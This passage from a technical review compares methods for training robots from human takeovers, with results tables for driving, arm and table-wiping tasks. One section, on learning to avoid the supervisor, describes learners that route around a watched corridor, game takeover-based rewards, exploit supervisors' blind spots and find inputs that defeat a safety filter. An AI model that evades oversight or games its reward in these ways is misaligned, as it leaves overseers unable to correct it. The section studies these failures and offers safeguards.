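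After a single round of at most 15 supervised runs, MILE did best or tied for best on all four simulated test tasks, which were three robot-arm tasks and a moon landing. In a longer test on two of the arm tasks, it matched its simulated expert within ten rounds of one run each. But the simulated expert used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so the test favoured MILE in the same way as EIL's simulation favoured EIL. On drawer opening, the imitation baselines also became competitive once they had a few complete demonstrations.

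The real-robot results are more persuasive. A person supervised an arm that had to put an octagonal block through a closely fitting hole. In this comparison, which did not include EIL, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved.

Ten people then supervised the same task to test how well MILE predicts takeovers. They were in control about 30 to 40% of the time, so a program that always predicted "no takeover" would have been right on 60 to 70% of steps. MILE beat both this baseline and an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds to predict takeovers. Most participants found the method effective enough and fast enough.

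In practice, the effort term c does not measure anyone's effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it separately for each task, from 3 for the moon landing to 150 for pressing a button, and also rescaled the normal distribution. MILE also predicts takeovers from the current state, although its networks receive the three previous states too. When a gripper hovers over a can for 40 steps, MILE predicts nearly the same chance of a takeover throughout, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people lose patience. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see how a failure develops.

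### Values for the actions a person overrode

While a person steers, the learner can still compute what it would have done. Each human-controlled step then provides both a good action and a rejected one. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the human action a_h a target value of +1 and the rejected action a_n a target value of −1:

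(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

They add a further loss for every recorded step, whoever was in control:

(Q(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))²

This is the Bellman equation without a reward, with γ as the discount factor and s′ as the next state. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads in five steps to a state with a value of 1 has a value of about 0.95. The uninterrupted steps have no labels and take their values from the states they lead to.

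Proxy value propagation does not penalize the steps before a takeover, and may even reinforce them. It assigns a value of −1 only to actions that the person overrode after taking control. If the person takes over after a swerve, the state following the last moment of the swerve contains a human action with a value of 1, so the formula pulls the value of the swerve towards 0.99.

Even so, it did well with real people. In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, the policy reached its destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 steps, compared with 47% for IWR and 5% for HG-DAgger. Without the Bellman term, its success rate was 22%. In another simulator, CARLA, it succeeded in 73% of runs. That rate fell to 33% when Peng and colleagues removed the uninterrupted steps, and also to 33% when they stopped sampling human and robot data equally. These figures come from the best checkpoints and, for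 most of the alternatives, have no measure of spread. Still, the drop after removing the uninterrupted steps is good evidence that such steps can be valuable, at least when a learner uses them to estimate where actions lead.

Peng and colleagues assume that the person always pays attention and demonstrates good actions, and they report that poor demonstrations damage learning. They also removed random variation from the learner's actions because supervisors found a jittery car exhausting to correct.

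### Preferences about where the robot was heading

EIL looks back from a takeover. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, look forward. Their method, PPL, predicts where the robot will be if it repeats its current action for ten steps, which is one second of driving, and shows the person the path. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over in advance. PPL then assumes that the person's action would have been better than the robot's in the present state and in each of the next L predicted states. For each of these states s̃, it adds the loss

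−ln σ(β · ln π(a_h | s̃) − β · ln π(a_n | s̃))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is 0.1. An ordinary cloning loss covers the corrections themselves. In the driving experiments, L was 4, so a takeover of 12 steps would yield 60 preferences: five for each step. PPL discards all the steps that nobody interrupted.

A large L covers more of the dangerous states the robot might reach, but the labels become less reliable because steering that is correct now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that includes both effects, and in their tests the success rate peaked at L = 4. Cloning alone succeeded in 42% of runs, preferences alone in 4%, and the two combined in 81%.

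Their comparison includes EIL. In the driving test with human supervisors, every method had 10,000 steps. The simulated supervisor was a trained neural network, and PPL had fewer steps than the others on driving and table wiping. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Method | Driving, human supervisor | Driving, simulated supervisor | Wiping a table, simulated supervisor | Fitting a nut, simulated supervisor |
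|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 1 | 11 | 53 | 25 |
| IWR | 23 | 33 | 51 | 29 |
| Proxy value propagation | 46 | 56 | 58 | 35 |
| PPL | 76 | 80 | 80 | 51 |

EIL performed worst of these four methods at driving. The person had to drive 69% of the time with EIL, compared with 29% with PPL. At wiping a table, EIL did about as well as IWR. The driving task was very different from the one EIL was built for, in which a model car scored 64 manoeuvres on five features. In the driving task, the learner had to use 259 sensor readings to choose continuous steering and acceleration.

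The timing of the takeovers also counts against using EIL here. The simulated driving supervisor checked the predicted path every ten steps and took over before anything went wrong, so every earlier stretch had passed the same check. If EIL treated the steps just before a takeover as bad, it would mostly penalize driving that the supervisor had just approved. When supervisors can preview the predicted path, EIL should penalize the rejected plan instead.

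PPL needs a reasonable prediction of the next second. In the driving simulator, its success rate fell only from 81% to 78% when the predictions came from a simple model of the car that treated all other traffic as stationary, instead of from the simulator itself. Contact between a gripper and a soft object would be harder to predict, and Cai and colleagues have not tested PPL on a real robot.

### A takeover as a penalty, a correction as a bonus

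Reinforcement learning offers the simplest label. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The learner maximises its total future reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.99 and an action makes a takeover certain 15 steps later, the action's value is about −0.86. If the takeover follows only half the time, the value is −0.43. Actions are penalised as far back as the learner can predict the takeover, so the builder doesn't have to choose a window of steps to blame.

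RLIF doesn't need good corrections, because it never has to copy them, but it does need the timing of takeovers to reflect how badly the robot is doing. In a simulated hopping task, the supervisor's own policy scored only about 15 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108. However, the supervisor timed its takeovers using a separate, much better estimate of value. With takeovers at random moments, RLIF still reached 75 on this task, so the timing accounts for only part of its success. For a simulated robot hand turning a pen, random timing cut the average score from 78 to 35. On a real arm with a human supervisor, RLIF inserted a peg successfully in every trial after six rounds, or about 20 minutes.

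Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, instead rewards the human-controlled steps. It requires a signal that the task has succeeded, r_task, and maintains two value estimates. Q_task learns from that signal alone. The other estimate, which guides the policy, has the target

r_task + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where b is a bonus for steps under human control and zero otherwise. Because the future part comes from Q_task, the bonus can't spread back to the mistake that led to the takeover. The policy also copies the corrections, but only with a small weight. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the task reward increasingly determines what the robot does.

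Teegavarapu and colleagues also applied Q-OIL to a robot foundation model, a large network pretrained on robot data that turns camera images and instructions into movements. For each task, they first fine-tuned the pretrained network on 25 human demonstrations. They then froze it and trained a small network to adjust its actions. Human-controlled steps received the bonus and served as examples to copy, while the robot's own steps received only the task reward. On a two-armed task of putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 trials. The same system without the bonus never completed the task, and its supervisor had to take over 36 times during training, compared with 17 for Q-OIL. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of trials and the system without the bonus in 30%, but each had only ten trials.

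### Learning to avoid mistakes or to avoid the supervisor

A learner that plans ahead to avoid a penalty can use any action that works. It can drive well, but it can also stay where nobody is watching or avoid doing anything that would prompt a takeover. The lander that hovered forever, described earlier, is a harmless example. In EIL, a takeover changes the scores of the recorded pairs and of pairs with similar features, but the learner doesn't plan, so it never estimates whether an action will lead to fewer takeovers later.

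Research on safe interruptibility concerns when a learner acquires an incentive to resist being overridden. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed that, of two standard algorithms, Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any rule that replaces the learner's chosen action with another.

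Suppose a delivery robot can take a watched corridor or a longer, unwatched one. Rushing through the watched corridor would earn a reward of 10, but the supervisor always slows the robot down, which reduces the reward to 6. Rushing through the unwatched corridor earns 9. Q-learning values a corridor by the best action available in it. Once it has learned the reward for rushing in each, it compares 10 with 9, chooses the watched corridor and gets slowed down every time. A version of Sarsa that values a corridor by the actions actually carried out compares 6 with 9 and avoids the supervisor. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward also avoid the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt also describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found inputs that made a filter fail to block its dangerous actions.

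Q-learning is indifferent to overrides only if the reward doesn't depend on them, and RLIF uses the takeover itself as the reward signal. Rushing through the watched corridor leads to a penalty, while going slowly there and rushing through the unwatched corridor both score zero. The reward therefore doesn't favour good behaviour over evasion, and RLIF will tend towards whichever is easier to learn. Switching to an algorithm that ignores overrides would not help, because the penalty would still be part of the reward.

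A bonus can cause the opposite problem. Before settling on their method, Peng and colleagues tried a reward of +1 for each human-controlled step in a preliminary experiment, but the policy learned nothing useful. They explain that a learner can collect this reward by behaving badly so that the person stays in control.

EIL removes the planning, but the robot can still learn evasion in other ways. If the robot turned into the watched corridor ten steps before the takeover, the turn falls inside the 15-step window and EIL labels it unacceptable. EIL labels the turn into the unwatched corridor acceptable, so it may learn to prefer that turn. If the robot turned into the watched corridor 30 steps before the takeover, EIL would label the turn acceptable, whereas RLIF could still give it a value of about −0.74. EIL's corrections also discourage evasion by showing the robot how to go slowly in the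 watched corridor. Once the robot does so, EIL will label the turn into that corridor acceptable in later runs.

A builder who chooses among the trained policies only by low takeover rate can accidentally bring the motive back, because this favours any policy that happens to avoid the supervisor. The effect is small with 24 policies but grows with the number tested. It is safer to judge policies by task completion and sensor-detected collisions as well as takeovers. Keeping information about the supervisor out of the learner's inputs also helps. A camera image that includes the supervisor's face can show whether anyone is watching, which the model car's five features can't represent.

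Neither EIL nor RLIF protects against failures that the supervisor misses. EIL labels them acceptable, RLIF gives them the same zero reward as perfect driving, and IWR imitates them. The risk is greater with RLIF than with EIL because a learner that plans can seek out a supervisor's blind spot once it has found one, whereas EIL only fails to learn that the behaviour there was bad. HG-DAgger and PPL learn nothing from a missed failure, which is an advantage if the supervisor is often distracted.

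### Matching the method to the recordings

The table includes LfDI, the method for late takeovers described earlier. The last column gives the conditions that suit each method, judging by its design and results. Few of these methods have been compared in a single experiment with human supervisors, so the column is only a guide to what to try.

| Method | Steps nobody interrupted | Where the blame falls | Suitable data and supervisor |
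|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards them | Nowhere | Good corrections, but unreliable timing |
| EIL | Keeps their scores below a threshold | A fixed window before the takeover | Little data, a short list of actions, informative features, and a prompt and consistent supervisor |
| LfDI | Ranks them against stretches that ended in a takeover | The whole stretch before the takeover | Many takeovers, often late, and a supervisor willing to grade them |
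| IWR | Copies them | Nowhere | A fairly capable robot and an attentive supervisor who sees each run through to success |
| Sirius | Copies them | A window before the takeover, which it largely ignores | As for IWR, with enough data to spare some |
| MILE | Treats them as evidence, weaker if taking over is laborious | The current state | Few runs and a supervisor who knows the robot's habits |
| Proxy value propagation | Gives them values based on where they lead | Actions overridden during the takeover | Tens of thousands of steps and a skilled, attentive supervisor |
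| PPL | Discards them | Predicted states after the takeover | A reliable short-term prediction and a supervisor who can see it |
| RLIF | Gives them a reward of zero | As far back as the learner can foresee the takeover | Plenty of practice, and a supervisor who judges well but may correct badly |
| Q-OIL | Gives them only the task reward | Nowhere | A detectable success signal and imperfect corrections |
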